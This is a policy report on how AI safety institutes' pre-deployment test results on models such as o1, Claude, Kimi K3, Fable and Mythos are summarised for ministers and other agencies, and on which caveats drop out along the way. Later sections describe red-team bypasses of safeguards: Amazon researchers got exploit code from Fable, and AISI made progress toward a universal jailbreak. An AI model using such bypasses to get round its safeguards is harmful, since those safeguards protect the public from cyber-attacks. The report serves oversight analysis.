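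The most serious omissions concerned what readers could infer from the results. Most of UK AISI's cyber tasks were at its two lowest levels of skill. Only two required an expert, and none was at the level of a state attacker, so UK AISI wrote that it could not assess the ceiling of o1's abilities. The summary on o1 omits this warning, US AISI's doubts about how biology scores relate to real risk, and any statement that the results do not show whether the model is safe. People outside the institutes then drew their own conclusions. The Center for AI Policy compared Claude to a product "failing key safety tests", which in other industries would lead to a recall, although the institutes had set no pass mark.

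Some of these caveats may have been lost by accident in drafting. The institutes evidently reused the Claude page for the o1 summary, which refers to "the upgraded model", a phrase that makes sense for Claude but not for o1. Caveats in the standard text seem to have survived. The note on margins of error and the closing paragraph on preliminary findings are practically identical in both summaries. The disclaimer about risk was in the Claude summary's section on safeguards, and the o1 summary has neither.

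Reusing standing text can obscure the fact that the same caveat matters more for some models than for others. Halving Claude's message limit in the American cyber test lowered its success rate by less than one percentage point, which suggests that raising the limit would have had a modest effect. o1, however, was still solving new challenges near the limit. The institutes wrote in both summaries that more time and resources "could expand the scope of findings", so a reader would not guess that the message limit mattered more for o1.

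In their technical report on Claude, the institutes warned that users would probably find more ways to bypass its safeguards, but they cut this caveat from their summary. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, did repeat it, presumably because it helped the case for more oversight. People defending a position may reliably mention the caveats that support it, but a minister who hears only from them will not hear about the uncertainties that weaken it.

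### What the reports leave to the person briefing a minister

The institutes made no recommendation on release. In both technical reports, they wrote that no one should read the results as an indication of whether a system is "safe or appropriate for release". They also did not estimate how likely or serious any harm would be, and said that doing so would require "a range of additional factors" outside the tests.

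OpenAI, the developer of o1, set the rule that linked the model's test results to its release. In its system card, the safety document published with the model, OpenAI (2024) stated that it could deploy only models that scored "medium" or below for risk once its protections were in place. The institutes neither published nor applied such a scale.

There is a good case for this restraint. Brief tests on a narrow set of tasks can't show that a model is safe. A company could also have advertised a government body's verdict as approval. But someone in government still has to interpret the results, and that person may know less about the tests than the people who ran them.

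A minister being briefed on o1 would want to know whether its release made the country less safe. The best argument in the published material is that o1 was mostly on par with models people could already use, so releasing it would add little danger. This is reasonable, but it concerns only the added risk from one model and doesn't show that the earlier models were harmless. If each new model is slightly better than the last, officials could write "on par" every few months while the total risk grew considerably.

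The minister would then ask what to do, and neither report helps with that. The official would have to choose between recommending pressure on OpenAI for stronger safeguards, a warning to the operators of important computer networks, or no action. The same scores could support any of these. If the briefing also leaves out the institutes' disclaimer, the minister may well mistake the official's judgement for a test finding.

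### What is known of private briefings

No briefing, submission or interagency memo about either test is public, and nothing is publicly known about what officials told ministers. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the caveats in the technical reports reached ministers.

Staff from other government bodies helped with some of the testing. Cyber specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read records of o1's attempts at the American challenges. US AISI and UK AISI wrote that these specialists gave opinions on how realistic the challenges were and what the model might be able to do in real operations, but the institutes did not publish those opinions. The institutes also wrote that experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology. In Britain, the Home Office, the interior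 ministry, suggested wording for some of the requests that UK AISI used to test Claude's safeguards. Staff in all these bodies could have passed on what they learned without waiting for a report, though no document shows that they did.

The unpublished British biology findings are another reason for caution. Officials with clearance may have received results either more or less worrying than the American ones. A minister's briefing may therefore have contained a finding that a comparison based on the public reports would miss.

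The two reports may not be typical of the institutes' work either. By January 2025 AISI had tested at least three frontier models before launch. One was Google's Gemini Ultra, according to people who spoke to TIME for *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). Two of them said the test had found no significant risks that weren't already known. AISI had not announced the test. TIME also reported that the institute often doesn't disclose whether companies acted on its findings, citing security and intellectual property.

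### Joint reports after 2024

The o1 report is the last joint pre-deployment report on an American model in UK AISI's list of publications up to October 2026. The institutes took part in an international exercise in July 2025, but its purpose was to improve methods for testing AI agents. UK AISI published its own evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, while CAISI published evaluations of Chinese models that were already available. In its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, for example, NIST described it as the most capable Chinese model at the time but still behind the leading American ones.

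Both institutes kept working with American developers, but much of what the public learned about this work came from the companies. CyberScoop reported that between May and August 2025, OpenAI gave UK AISI prototypes of its safeguards and versions of its models without any protections. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes weaknesses that government testers found and what the company did about them. This kind of work may improve safety more than a published score does, but it also lets the developer choose which findings to describe, and a company has an obvious reason to prefer those it has already fixed.

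UK AISI and CAISI published together again in July 2026, on the Chinese model Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared after Moonshot AI had launched the model but before it released the weights, the files that let anyone run the model on their own computers. The leading American models achieved full exploits on 20 of 41 tasks and Kimi K3 on none, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

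The institutes worded their main warning differently from the warnings of 2024. They wrote that Kimi K3 could autonomously attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if someone directed it to and gave it initial network access. These conditions are part of the finding, so the sentence is hard to quote without them. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* kept them, reporting that the model had completed the attack in one of ten attempts, on a deliberately vulnerable network, after the evaluators had given it access.

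## How a submission or briefing is drafted, and who drafts it

The institutes' assessment of Kimi K3 includes the conditions of its finding in the finding itself. Someone in government has to fit a sentence like that into a two- or three-page paper that asks a minister to do something, which in Britain is called a submission. AISI's submissions are not public, so what follows on their form and clearance is general civil service practice. More is known about the duties of AISI's staff, which the institute describes in its job adverts.

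### From commission to record

A submission usually starts with a request for advice, called a commission, from the minister or another department. Officials may also start one themselves if they decide that the minister needs to know something. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has a red team that attacks models' safeguards and gets more requests than it can meet. AISI's job advert *Delivery Advisor, Red Team* (2026) sought someone to sort the commissions the team receives from the rest of AISI, other departments, national security bodies and foreign partners.

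The wording of a request for a briefing affects the caveats in the answer. If a minister asks what a test found, an official can report the result and its limits. Saying whether a model is dangerous requires going beyond the test, and the official may not make clear which parts of the answer are guesswork.

An official then writes a draft, normally to the department's template. One detailed template is in DWP's *Freedom of Information request 248/2011* (2011), a release from the Department for Work and Pensions, which runs benefits and state pensions. Its main parts come in this order:

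| Part | What goes in it | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Issue | What the minister has to decide or read, and what it would cost | 100 words |
| Recommendation | What officials want the minister to do, such as "agree" or "note" | Brief |
| Timing | The deadline, with a reason if it is urgent | Must fit on one page with the two parts above |
| Discussion | Background, arguments, evidence, risks, legal and press advice | Two pages, readable in under five minutes |
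| Clearance | The most senior official who approved the paper, and the teams that did | None given |
| Annexes | Supporting detail | None given |

Other teams then comment on the draft. Lawyers, economists, the finance team, the press office and special advisers (political appointees who work for the minister) may all want changes. Greenway (2017), a former civil servant, called this a "sign-off gauntlet" in *Submissions of authority*. He had seen drafts go round a department for months without the minister knowing that anyone was working on them.

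Revising a submission after comments can change its substance as well as its style. The Northern Ireland Department of Finance's *Standards of Conduct Section 6 Private Occupations* (2026) includes an email in which an official sends a colleague a submission for the minister. The official had incorporated the colleague's comments and also changed the recommendation "slightly", to propose consulting the trade unions. The submission was about civil servants' outside jobs, and the change was probably harmless. But if a submission on AI were changed in this way after a scientist had approved it, the approval would not cover the new recommendation.

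A senior official then clears the submission and so takes responsibility for it. DWP asks authors to name this person and say which teams have agreed. Its examples include finance, legal and parliamentary teams, but not the people who produced the evidence. Senior clearance is common elsewhere in government. For instance, the *Updated Desk Note on Direct Ministerial Appointments*, which covers jobs that ministers fill without a competition, tells officials to give the minister written advice that a senior civil servant has cleared.

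The cleared paper goes to the minister's private office. *Ministers’ ways of working*, a guide for officials, describes this office as a small team that supports the minister's duties and decisions. Private office sorts the urgent papers from the rest and puts them in the minister's "box", the day's package of reading. *Handling submissions as a special adviser*, a guide from the Institute for Government think tank, quotes a former adviser who could receive 30 to 50 submissions a day. In some departments, a special adviser must approve everything before it reaches the minister.

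Special advisers get through this volume partly by what one of them called "pattern matching", predicting the minister's answer from a similar paper a few months earlier. That is sensible for routine business but risky for papers on AI tests. For example, an adviser who treated a paper on o1 as a repeat of one on Claude would miss that the message limit mattered more for o1.

Finally, the minister agrees, refuses, chooses an option or asks for more work, and the private office tells the officials. The submission becomes the formal record of the decision. If something later goes wrong, an inquiry would check the submission to see what the minister knew, and would not find a caveat that someone mentioned only in conversation.

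### Why the recommendation comes first

Spending five minutes on each of 30 to 50 submissions would take a minister two and a half to four hours a day, not counting annexes. The figure of 30 to 50 comes from one adviser, and ministers may well see fewer papers than their advisers do. Still, the workload explains the order of the template. The first page gives the question, what officials want and how soon they need an answer. If the request sounds sensible and nobody objects, the minister can agree and move on. The evidence comes later because only a minister who has doubts needs it.

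This order also forces officials to commit to a view. A paper that opened with twenty pages of test results would leave the minister to interpret them.

Greenway thinks a short paper is perfect for a well-defined choice, such as which of three ways to change a regulation. But many decisions depend on a judgement about something highly uncertain. For these, Greenway thinks the format pushes officials into listing a few options with risks attached, which amounts to guessing. Ministers then often can't see the assumptions behind the recommendation.

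DWP's template supports this criticism. Its heading for risks covers the risks of each option, and the example given is damage to the department's reputation. Under "Evidence", officials have to make sure that the recommendation is backed by relevant evidence "or at least refers to it". The template has no heading for the quality of the evidence. Officials could discuss it under any of the headings, but someone in a hurry could complete the whole form without mentioning it.

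The template also makes the annex a poor place for a caveat. DWP warns that "if it is not in the main submission it probably will not be read". An official could attach the whole technical report on o1 and truthfully claim to have given the minister every limitation in it, without the minister reading any of them. DWP does ask for a short summary of any long annex that the minister must consider, but this shortens the material again, and someone has to decide what to leave out.

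A welfare department's guidance from 2011 is only indirect evidence of how officials write about AI today, but the length of briefings seems to have changed little. Greenway described the typical submission in 2017 as a structured three-page note with annexes, and AISI now asks applicants for one senior policy job to write a ministerial briefing of at most two pages.

Briefings follow similar rules. For a meeting, DWP asks for a one-page note with the aims and the points the minister should make, then background, "lines to take" (agreed answers to likely questions) and "elephant traps" (hidden dangers in the subject). Someone other than the drafter must double-check all the data. Caveats are particularly likely to be left out of lines to take, because the minister has to say these lines aloud, and few people can say "though the test covered only 40 challenges" in a television interview without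 sounding evasive.

### An invented example

Suppose an official had to tell a minister in late 2024 about the American cyber test of o1. Both paragraphs below are invented, and neither comes from a real submission. The figures are those in the joint report. A careless official might write:

> OpenAI's new model, o1, is significantly better at hacking than any earlier model. In government tests it succeeded in 45% of cyber-attacks, up from 35%. It can also break encryption that no other model could break. We therefore recommend that you press OpenAI for stronger safeguards before release.

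A careful official might write:

> In a short test, an early version of OpenAI's o1 solved 18 of 40 hacking-competition challenges, and the best existing models in the comparison solved 14. That gap is too small to show that o1 is better at such challenges in general, and the released version might score higher. The challenges leave out much of what a real attacker must do, so we cannot tell from this test whether releasing o1 would put British networks at greater risk. We judge that the result does not by itself justify new action, and we recommend that you note it.

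The caveats depend on a few words in each sentence:

| Careless wording | Careful wording | The caveat |
|---|---|---|
| "significantly better at hacking" | "too small to show that o1 is better" | The gap could be due to chance |
| "45% of cyber-attacks" | "18 of 40 hacking-competition challenges" | The test was small and used puzzles |
| "any earlier model" | "the best existing models in the comparison" | The testers compared o1 with only a few models |
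| None | "a short test", "an early version", "might score higher" | The test may understate what o1 can do |
| None | "cannot tell us whether" | A score does not measure harm |
| "We therefore recommend" | "Our own judgement is" | Officials reached this conclusion, and the testers did not |

Both percentages in the careless version are correct, so a colleague who checked them against the technical report, as DWP requires for briefings, would find nothing wrong with them. But o1 solved 45% of a set of challenges, which the official has wrongly described as attacks.

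"Significantly" is a problem because it has two meanings. A minister will take it to mean "a lot", while a statistician uses it for a gap that chance would rarely produce, and o1's four-challenge lead is not such a gap. The sentence about encryption has a similar problem, because it refers to the three cryptography puzzles that only o1 solved, and these don't show whether o1 could break the encryption that protects a bank. The careful version leaves the puzzles out, which is reasonable because it is only four sentences long, but a minister who asked about cryptography should be told that there were only three and that o1 solved two of them unreliably.

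The testers' warning that a better version might score higher is a reason for worry, so an official could keep the first three sentences of the careful paragraph and end with advice to press OpenAI rather than "note". The minister would then know that the advice rested on officials' concern about what the test had missed, and could argue with it.

The careful version has 98 words and the careless one 47, so the careful version would take up almost all the words allowed in DWP's "Issue" section. An official with less room could write, "o1 did slightly better than existing models on a small set of hacking puzzles, which cannot show whether its release puts British networks at greater risk." This 26-word sentence leaves out the warning about the early version and the point about chance, but it keeps the caveat that matters most to the decision. The careless version could have included that caveat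 in place of the words about encryption.

### Who does the writing at AISI

AISI's job adverts are detailed, and together they cover most of the steps between a test and advice to a minister. But they describe what AISI wants from a post, and the actual work may differ. They also don't show who wrote any particular submission.

Ian Hogarth, chair of the AI Security Institute (AISI), recalled in its *Fourth progress report* (2024) that when he arrived in June 2023, the department employed one AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who advised the Secretary of State on AI policy. An expert in that position could explain a finding to the minister without anyone else rewriting it. AISI now has about 200 staff, and a result may pass through several kinds of people before it reaches the minister.

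The researchers who build and run the tests are also expected to explain them, although job adverts from the AI Security Institute (AISI) differ on how much of this they do alone. *Research Scientist*, an advert on IT Jobs Watch, describes a post in the Strategic Awareness team whose holder works with policy advisers and with colleagues who specialise in communicating findings to decision-makers. In another advert, for a research post on threats from AI, AISI wants people who can reason about "complex and uncertain scenarios" and themselves explain their findings to policymakers.

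Research leads have more contact with the rest of government. The AI Security Institute's *Workstream Lead* advert is for someone to set a team's research direction and make sure its work answers "critical policy and operational questions". Government experts and policymakers are to have a say in what the team studies. This could prevent some bad summaries, because a test designed around a minister's question needs less interpretation. It could also tempt a team to present its test as an answer to the question even if the two are only loosely related.

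A separate group of non-researchers manages the testing. The AI Security Institute's *AI Model Evaluations* advert is for an official to lead test exercises with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, often before a model's release and on tight timetables. The job pays between £44,195 and £48,620 and requires no experience with AI. One of its duties is to "ensure reports are agreed by Senior Civil Servants across Whitehall, and Ministers". The institute doesn't specify which reports it means or whether those who agree them can change the wording. Senior officials and ministers may therefore have a say over a technical report before it is finished and other officials shorten it. If so, comparing that report with later summaries would not reveal any caveats they had added or removed at that stage.

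Delivery staff in the AI Security Institute's (AISI's) red team also write for outsiders. The delivery adviser produces memos, slides and "rapid briefs", presents to non-technical audiences, and gets clearance from senior staff and the communications team. In one sample project, a presentation at No 10, the adviser works out the content with researchers and builds the slides. AISI looks for people who can explain "trade-offs under uncertainty", and warns applicants who want to do research themselves that the job may not suit them. According to the *Head of Strategy and Delivery* advert, the adviser's senior colleague gives researchers guidance on turning technical research into "impactful policy advice". AISI's cyber team has a similar post, which the *Strategy and Delivery Adviser* advert describes as partly translating complex research for policy audiences.

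The strategy team works most closely on ministers' papers. It had nine members when the AI Security Institute (AISI) published its *Strategy Lead* advert, which makes the post-holder responsible for "all cross-cutting AI security advice to Ministers" and for briefing them on parliamentary business. A more junior colleague writes "briefings and submissions for ministers" and brings in researchers' views, according to AISI's *Strategy Associate* advert. Knowledge of AI is desirable for the junior post but not essential. AISI does require the ability to identify "what evidence would change the answer", which is similar to the information in a good caveat.

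AISI uses the two-page ministerial briefing to test whether applicants for the strategy lead post can explain technical details clearly to a non-expert, set them in their political and security context, and structure the advice for senior decision-makers. These three aims do not include conveying how uncertain the evidence is, though the advert asks elsewhere for "clear, accurate advice". AISI encourages applicants to use AI to write the briefing, but they have to explain which model they used and what they asked it to do. Language models may therefore already be drafting some of the papers about language models. That is fine if the official checks the draft against the technical report and knows enough to notice a missing caveat.

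The strategy team is also responsible for "securing the political support AISI needs to operate". This conflicts with caution, because a striking finding helps win support more than a heavily qualified one. AISI seems aware of the danger, since it also describes the team as a source of "friendly scrutiny" that keeps the institute honest about its impact. But an institute can be honest about its impact without reporting a test honestly, so it would be safer if someone with no stake in AISI's standing also read the papers.

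The AI Security Institute's *Director AISI* advert describes the director and the chief research officer as equal co-leaders, with the director leading on policy, national security and operations, and the chief research officer on scientific direction. The director is responsible for advising ministers, but the two are to work together to keep the advice "grounded in robust technical understanding" and "decision-ready". This division may have changed since, because de Zoete and Burnikell both signed the November 2026 letter to the prime minister as directors. AISI has also had a chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and a research director, Chris Summerfield. Its website mentions their work at AI companies and the University of Oxford, but doesn't mention any duty to check what ministers read.

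Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung could bypass all of this because she was both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. She could correct a bad summary immediately. But she was also advising on how important findings were from an institute she helped to run, and a prime minister who relied on her had less reason to hear from anyone else. She has since given up both full-time posts to become the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The Cabinet Office promised a new adviser to the prime minister "in due course".

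The taskforce's leader, Ollie Ilott, is a former director of AISI who knows the tests well. He now runs the taskforce from the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). Downing Street therefore still has people who can interpret a pass rate, even without a shared adviser. It is not public whether they see AISI's submissions before the prime minister does.

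### What is known about CAISI

There is no comparable public account of who turns CAISI's test results into advice for the Commerce Secretary or the White House. CAISI's budget is much smaller than AISI's, so it probably can't afford a similar strategy team, and its testers and managers may well write more of the advice themselves. Its acting director also runs NIST and has to clear papers for that whole agency.

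If the three senior CAISI officials do move to the White House, the president's advisers will be working with people who know the tests, which was also the advantage of having Leung in Downing Street. The arrangement would have the same weakness too, because much of what the officials passed on might never be written down.

### Researchers, policy staff or both

AISI's job adverts describe both researchers explaining their own findings and policy staff writing on the researchers' behalf. Both happen, but the public record doesn't show how often. The choice matters because researchers and policy staff tend to lose different caveats.

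If the person who ran the test briefs the minister on o1, the minister can ask how much better o1 was, what the testers compared it with and whether another week would have changed the result. A two-page paper cannot anticipate all of these questions. The researcher also knows which caveats matter for this model and which are standard text. DWP presumably had similar reasons for telling its officials that whoever writes a submission should attend meetings with the minister.

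The minister will eventually ask the researcher, "Should I be worried?" The researcher is an expert on the test challenges but may know little about the defences of British hospitals or the government's legal powers. Any answer will still sound like a finding because it comes from the person who ran the test. A researcher who avoids giving an opinion may make the opposite mistake and list a dozen limitations with equal emphasis, so that the minister remembers none of them.

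A researcher's job can also affect how they describe the results. "We try really hard to get the answers out," Xander Davies, the head of the red team, told The New York Times. That is the right attitude for someone attacking a safeguard, but ministers need to know how much effort the attack took. A live demonstration makes that effort easier to overlook, because anyone who watches a chatbot give instructions for making anthrax will remember it but may forget that an algorithm had to send thousands of prompts first.

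Policy staff are better placed to connect a finding to a decision because they know what the government can legally do, what other departments will object to and what the minister decided last time. An accurate paragraph about o1 is of little use if the recommendation below it asks for something the minister has no power to order. Policy staff can also combine cyber, biology and safeguard results from teams that each see only their own, and may be more sceptical of a benchmark than the people who spent months building it.

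An official who drafts a submission without having run the test has to rely on what the testers wrote. Under pressure, that will often mean the summary, such as the "on par" verdict on o1, without the warnings in the technical report. Greenway argues that submissions reward artful drafters, who become known for getting papers approved. A caveat that makes a recommendation look shaky invites questions and delay, so a drafter who wants quick approval has a reason to cut it.

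The two groups could also draft together, with a researcher approving the final text. In the careful paragraph about o1, the researcher would be responsible for the first three sentences, which cover the test and what can be concluded from it, and the policy official would be responsible for the fourth. The researcher should still read the whole paper, because accurate sentences can mislead if the drafter includes only the alarming results. The UN climate panel gives its scientists a comparable role in checking its summaries for governments.

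Submissions that follow DWP's template already list the teams that have cleared them. Adding a researcher's name would take one more line and give the minister someone to call.

AISI's director and chief research officer share responsibility for the technical basis of advice, and its strategy staff bring in researchers' views. JobLeads' *Technical Engagement Lead*, an advert for another AISI post in Strategic Awareness, requires both a research record and experience of explaining AI to non-specialists. But the adverts for strategy staff mention researchers' input and not their approval of the final text. Unless researchers also check that text, a later editor's change from "might" to "will" could go uncorrected.

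Joint drafting also has problems. The clearance process Greenway describes is already long, and a researcher with a veto could delay a paper over a detail that makes no difference to the decision. Limiting the researcher's approval to statements about the test would help. Researchers may insist on so many qualifications that the minister learns nothing from the paragraph, and a word limit would help with that. Ministers may also read the researcher's name as support for the recommendation, so the clearance line would have to state what the researcher had checked.

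For a submission that relies heavily on a test result, joint drafting still looks like the best of the three options, because it is the only one in which someone who knows the test reads the text that the minister will receive. If the minister needs an answer within hours, a conversation with the researcher is better than a paper no researcher has seen, as long as someone writes down the main caveats afterwards. Policy staff can safely work alone when they reuse text that researchers have approved for the same purpose.

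The approval has to come after the last substantive change, when the least time is left. Developers' release dates determine the schedule for much of AISI's testing, and DWP's guidance allows for submissions that need a reply the next day. An official who receives a reworded recommendation at nine in the evening will be tempted to send it without asking the research team to check it again. AISI could reduce the temptation by keeping a researcher on call for each test until the minister has decided.

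## How findings reach other agencies and governments

Ministers rely on officials to explain what a test result means, but another government agency can often interpret the result itself. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, employs people whose job is to break into computers. It knows which foreign groups are trying to break into computers too, and its staff can read classified details that a public report leaves out. It also has its own powers and may act on a finding before any minister has seen it.

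Specialists at other agencies need different caveats from ministers. An NSA specialist needs to know the exact test conditions in order to correct for them, such as which version of the model the testers used, whether its safeguards were on and how many attempts it had, but doesn't need a warning that hacking-competition puzzles are simpler than real attacks. The agency will then usually combine the result with its own intelligence and write new advice, and people who read that advice may be unable to tell which parts come from the test.

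How another agency can use a finding also depends on whether the institute shares a score, a judgement or a recommendation. The agency can check a score, such as 18 of 40 challenges solved, but the score alone doesn't show that the model is dangerous. A judgement, such as "this model would help an unskilled attacker", also relies on assumptions about attackers. An agency can follow a recommendation, such as delaying a release, without seeing the score or judgement behind it.

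### Reporting duties in the United States

The US AI Safety Institute tried to bring other agencies' experts in before a result existed. In November 2024 it set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chaired. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the founding members were:

- the Defense Department, with the NSA and the department's own AI office
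- the Energy Department, with ten national laboratories
- the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency
- Homeland Security, with its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

The members were to develop tests together and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises. This work was to cover subjects ranging from nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. By May 2026, CAISI was in charge and participants came from more than ten agencies.

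This arrangement should prevent some misunderstandings. A weapons scientist at a national laboratory can object to a badly designed task before anyone scores a model on it, and will later know what the score covers. But several agencies have to agree on the joint assessment, and if one of them thinks the evidence is weak, its doubts may lead only to vaguer wording. NIST's announcement does not explain how members settle such disagreements.

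NIST presented TRAINS as a way to carry out National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden had issued in October 2024. The memorandum, archived by the American Presidency Project, gave the institute two reporting duties. Under the first, the institute had 180 days to seek voluntary pre-release tests of at least two frontier models. It was to share "the results of risks identified" and any suitable mitigations with the president's national security adviser, the developer and, "as appropriate", other agencies.

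The second duty was a report to the president, through the national security adviser, at least once a year. It had to include a summary of:

- the findings of safety assessments that the institute had carried out or received
- whether the institute had deemed mitigations necessary, and how well they had worked
- "the adequacy of the science-based tools and methods" behind the assessments.

The last item is unusual because it required the testers to tell the president how good their tests were. DWP's template for submissions has no such heading. But the requirement applied only to the yearly report. The feedback before a release had to include risks and mitigations, but not how reliable the test was, so the president could have learned of a weak method months after officials had acted on its result. A yearly summary of methods would also be a poor place to explain that one score depended on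 a message limit.

Biden's memorandum also spread the work of interpreting test results across several agencies. Any agency that tested AI systems for safety had to send its results to the institute within 30 days of finishing. For chemical and biological tests, Homeland Security was to "interpret and contextualize evaluation results", so a department with threat information would judge what danger a score implied. The Energy Department had to write its own yearly assessment of nuclear and radiological risks and recommend whether to take corrective action. The institute would then be the main channel for telling a developer that its model could seriously harm the public. An NSA finding would therefore have passed through a civilian standards agency before reaching the company. This would have added a rewrite, but also given someone who knew the model a chance to catch mistakes.

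The first yearly report was due in July 2025. By then Biden had left office and Lutnick had turned the institute into CAISI. It is unclear whether anyone delivered the report, and the memorandum did not require the institute to publish it.

This duty no longer applies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed in June, "rescinds and replaces" Biden's memorandum. Trump addressed it to 15 officials, not including the Commerce Secretary, who oversees CAISI. It contains no equivalent requirement to report on frontier models. The closest requirement is for the Secretary of War, acting through the NSA's director, and the Director of National Intelligence to submit standard methods for testing national security AI to two White House officials. Trump also ordered a classified annex, so a secret reporting duty may exist.

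### Who can check a finding

An agency with its own experts can check a finding only if it also has access to the model. By April 2026 Anthropic had given Mythos, its most capable model at hacking, to more than 40 organisations, but not to CISA, which helps to protect banks and power plants from cyber-attacks. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the NSA was using the model and CAISI was reportedly testing it. An Anthropic official told Axios that the company had briefed CISA on what Mythos could do. CISA therefore had the developer's summary but couldn't test the model itself to see what the summary had missed.

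Findings that pass by word of mouth are even harder to check. At a Senate hearing on 11 June 2026, Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours". KIRO 7, a Seattle television station, reported that Warner attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, head of the NSA. The Economist repeated the remark, and about a week later people on social media were claiming that Mythos had "hacked the NSA". According to Tom's Hardware, the journalist who wrote the Economist article then explained that this was false and that the break-ins had happened during an authorised internal test, in which Mythos worked alongside other tools.

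The NSA declined to comment, so the public doesn't know what access its testers gave Mythos at the start or how much they helped it. Both would greatly affect how alarming the result is. The Next Web (2026) noted that experts still disagree about how to interpret such a test on classified networks. Rudd may well have explained the conditions to Warner, but Warner had only one sentence in which to convey them at a hearing on another subject. If the NSA had written a note that gave the result and its conditions in the same sentence, as the Kimi K3 assessment did, the conditions would have been harder to leave out.

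### The June 2026 executive order

Under the White House order of 2 June 2026, the NSA has a larger role than CAISI in interpreting cyber tests. The NSA's director makes the final decision on when a model's cyber abilities make it a "covered frontier model", and is to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. NIST has input into how the agencies design the process, but the order does not list it among those to be consulted on this decision.

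Developers can volunteer to let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other "trusted partners". These partners, whom the government helps choose, may have the model for some time before the public does.

Most officials will receive the result of this process as a label, either covered or not covered. Two models with almost the same score could get different labels. The margin of error that would reveal this is in a classified assessment, which the agencies share with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Measurement error could therefore decide how the government treats a model, although it is rarely what matters most in an ordinary briefing.

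Outsiders can't tell how the NSA deals with borderline cases, because the administration has not published the framework. Conner pointed out in October that even the range of models it covers was still unclear.

The launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gave the public little idea of what any government tests had found. On 26 June the company released the model only to a small group of partners, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said this was "at the request of the US government". The administration approved a wide launch in July, according to the Center for American Progress. Altman disclosed the government's request, but no score or judgement that would help anyone assess whether it was reasonable.

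### The export controls on Fable and Mythos

The US government's action against Anthropic in June 2026 is the best documented case of a finding about an AI model moving between agencies. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 went with fewer safeguards to selected organisations that used it to defend their own software. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either version. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both off for everyone and did not restore public access to Fable until 1 July.

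These events began when researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way round Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic about it. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) and *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reconstruct what happened next, mostly from anonymous sources. *How the world's top AI models were revived* (Axios, 2026) and *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) cover the later steps.

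| Date | Handover | What the sender passed on | What dropped out or stayed unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, to White House officials and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent | News of the bypass and, reportedly, the researchers' report | Jassy's concern about other companies' models, which the controls did not cover |
| 12 June | The government to Anthropic | An order, first by phone with a 90-minute deadline, then by letter | The details of the finding |
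| Second half of June | CAISI and the NSA to Anthropic and, presumably, the agency heads who approved the return of the models | A judgement that Anthropic's first changes were inadequate | The tests behind the judgement, and the standard Anthropic had to meet |
| 30 June | Anthropic to the public | A paraphrase of CAISI's opinion of the safeguards | CAISI's own words |

Jassy raised the bypass on a call officials had arranged about something else, and they told him to speak to Bessent. A technical result therefore reached a cabinet member through a company's chief executive, without passing through any government testing team. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning. What they said is not public, so they may have supplied evidence that nobody outside has assessed.

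An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not reach the level of Mythos. Someone in government may therefore have considered Jassy's wider worry and rejected it. If so, the caveat reached the people who made the decision.

#### What Amazon found

Anthropic's account of the finding changed during June. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the order, described the technique as essentially asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, and said a demonstration had turned up a few minor, already known flaws. Anthropic's post of 30 June added that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic may not have had all the facts on the first night, but its early summary omitted the detail that would most worry a security official.

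Anthropic then compared Fable with other models. Three less capable models found the same flaws, and all eight that it tried for the exploit produced the same demonstration. The company concluded that the bypass exposed no ability unique to Mythos. The institutes made the same kind of comparison with reference models in 2024, though Anthropic has an obvious interest in the result.

Some outside experts agreed with the company. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic showed it to her. She wrote that what it described was "not a jailbreak" and that the researchers had asked for help that defenders need (Ma, 2026, *‘It’s not a jailbreak’*). Other cybersecurity experts told the administration in an open letter that leading models from other companies had the same weakness.

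Officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous abilities. The two sides may have been answering different questions. Anthropic compared what Fable had produced in Amazon's test with what weaker models could produce. Officials seem to have been more concerned about what else someone who bypassed the safeguards might get from Fable, which shares its underlying model with Mythos. Amazon's result can't show that, because a technique that worked for routine tasks might fail for a serious attack. The government would need a test of whether the bypass also worked for more harmful requests, and it has published none.

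#### What the British institute had found

AISI had evidence closer to that question. On 9 June Xander Davies, the head of its red team, wrote on X that his colleagues had got Fable to give malicious answers to single questions within a few hours. After two more days they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of a malicious task. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Davies described this as "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour.

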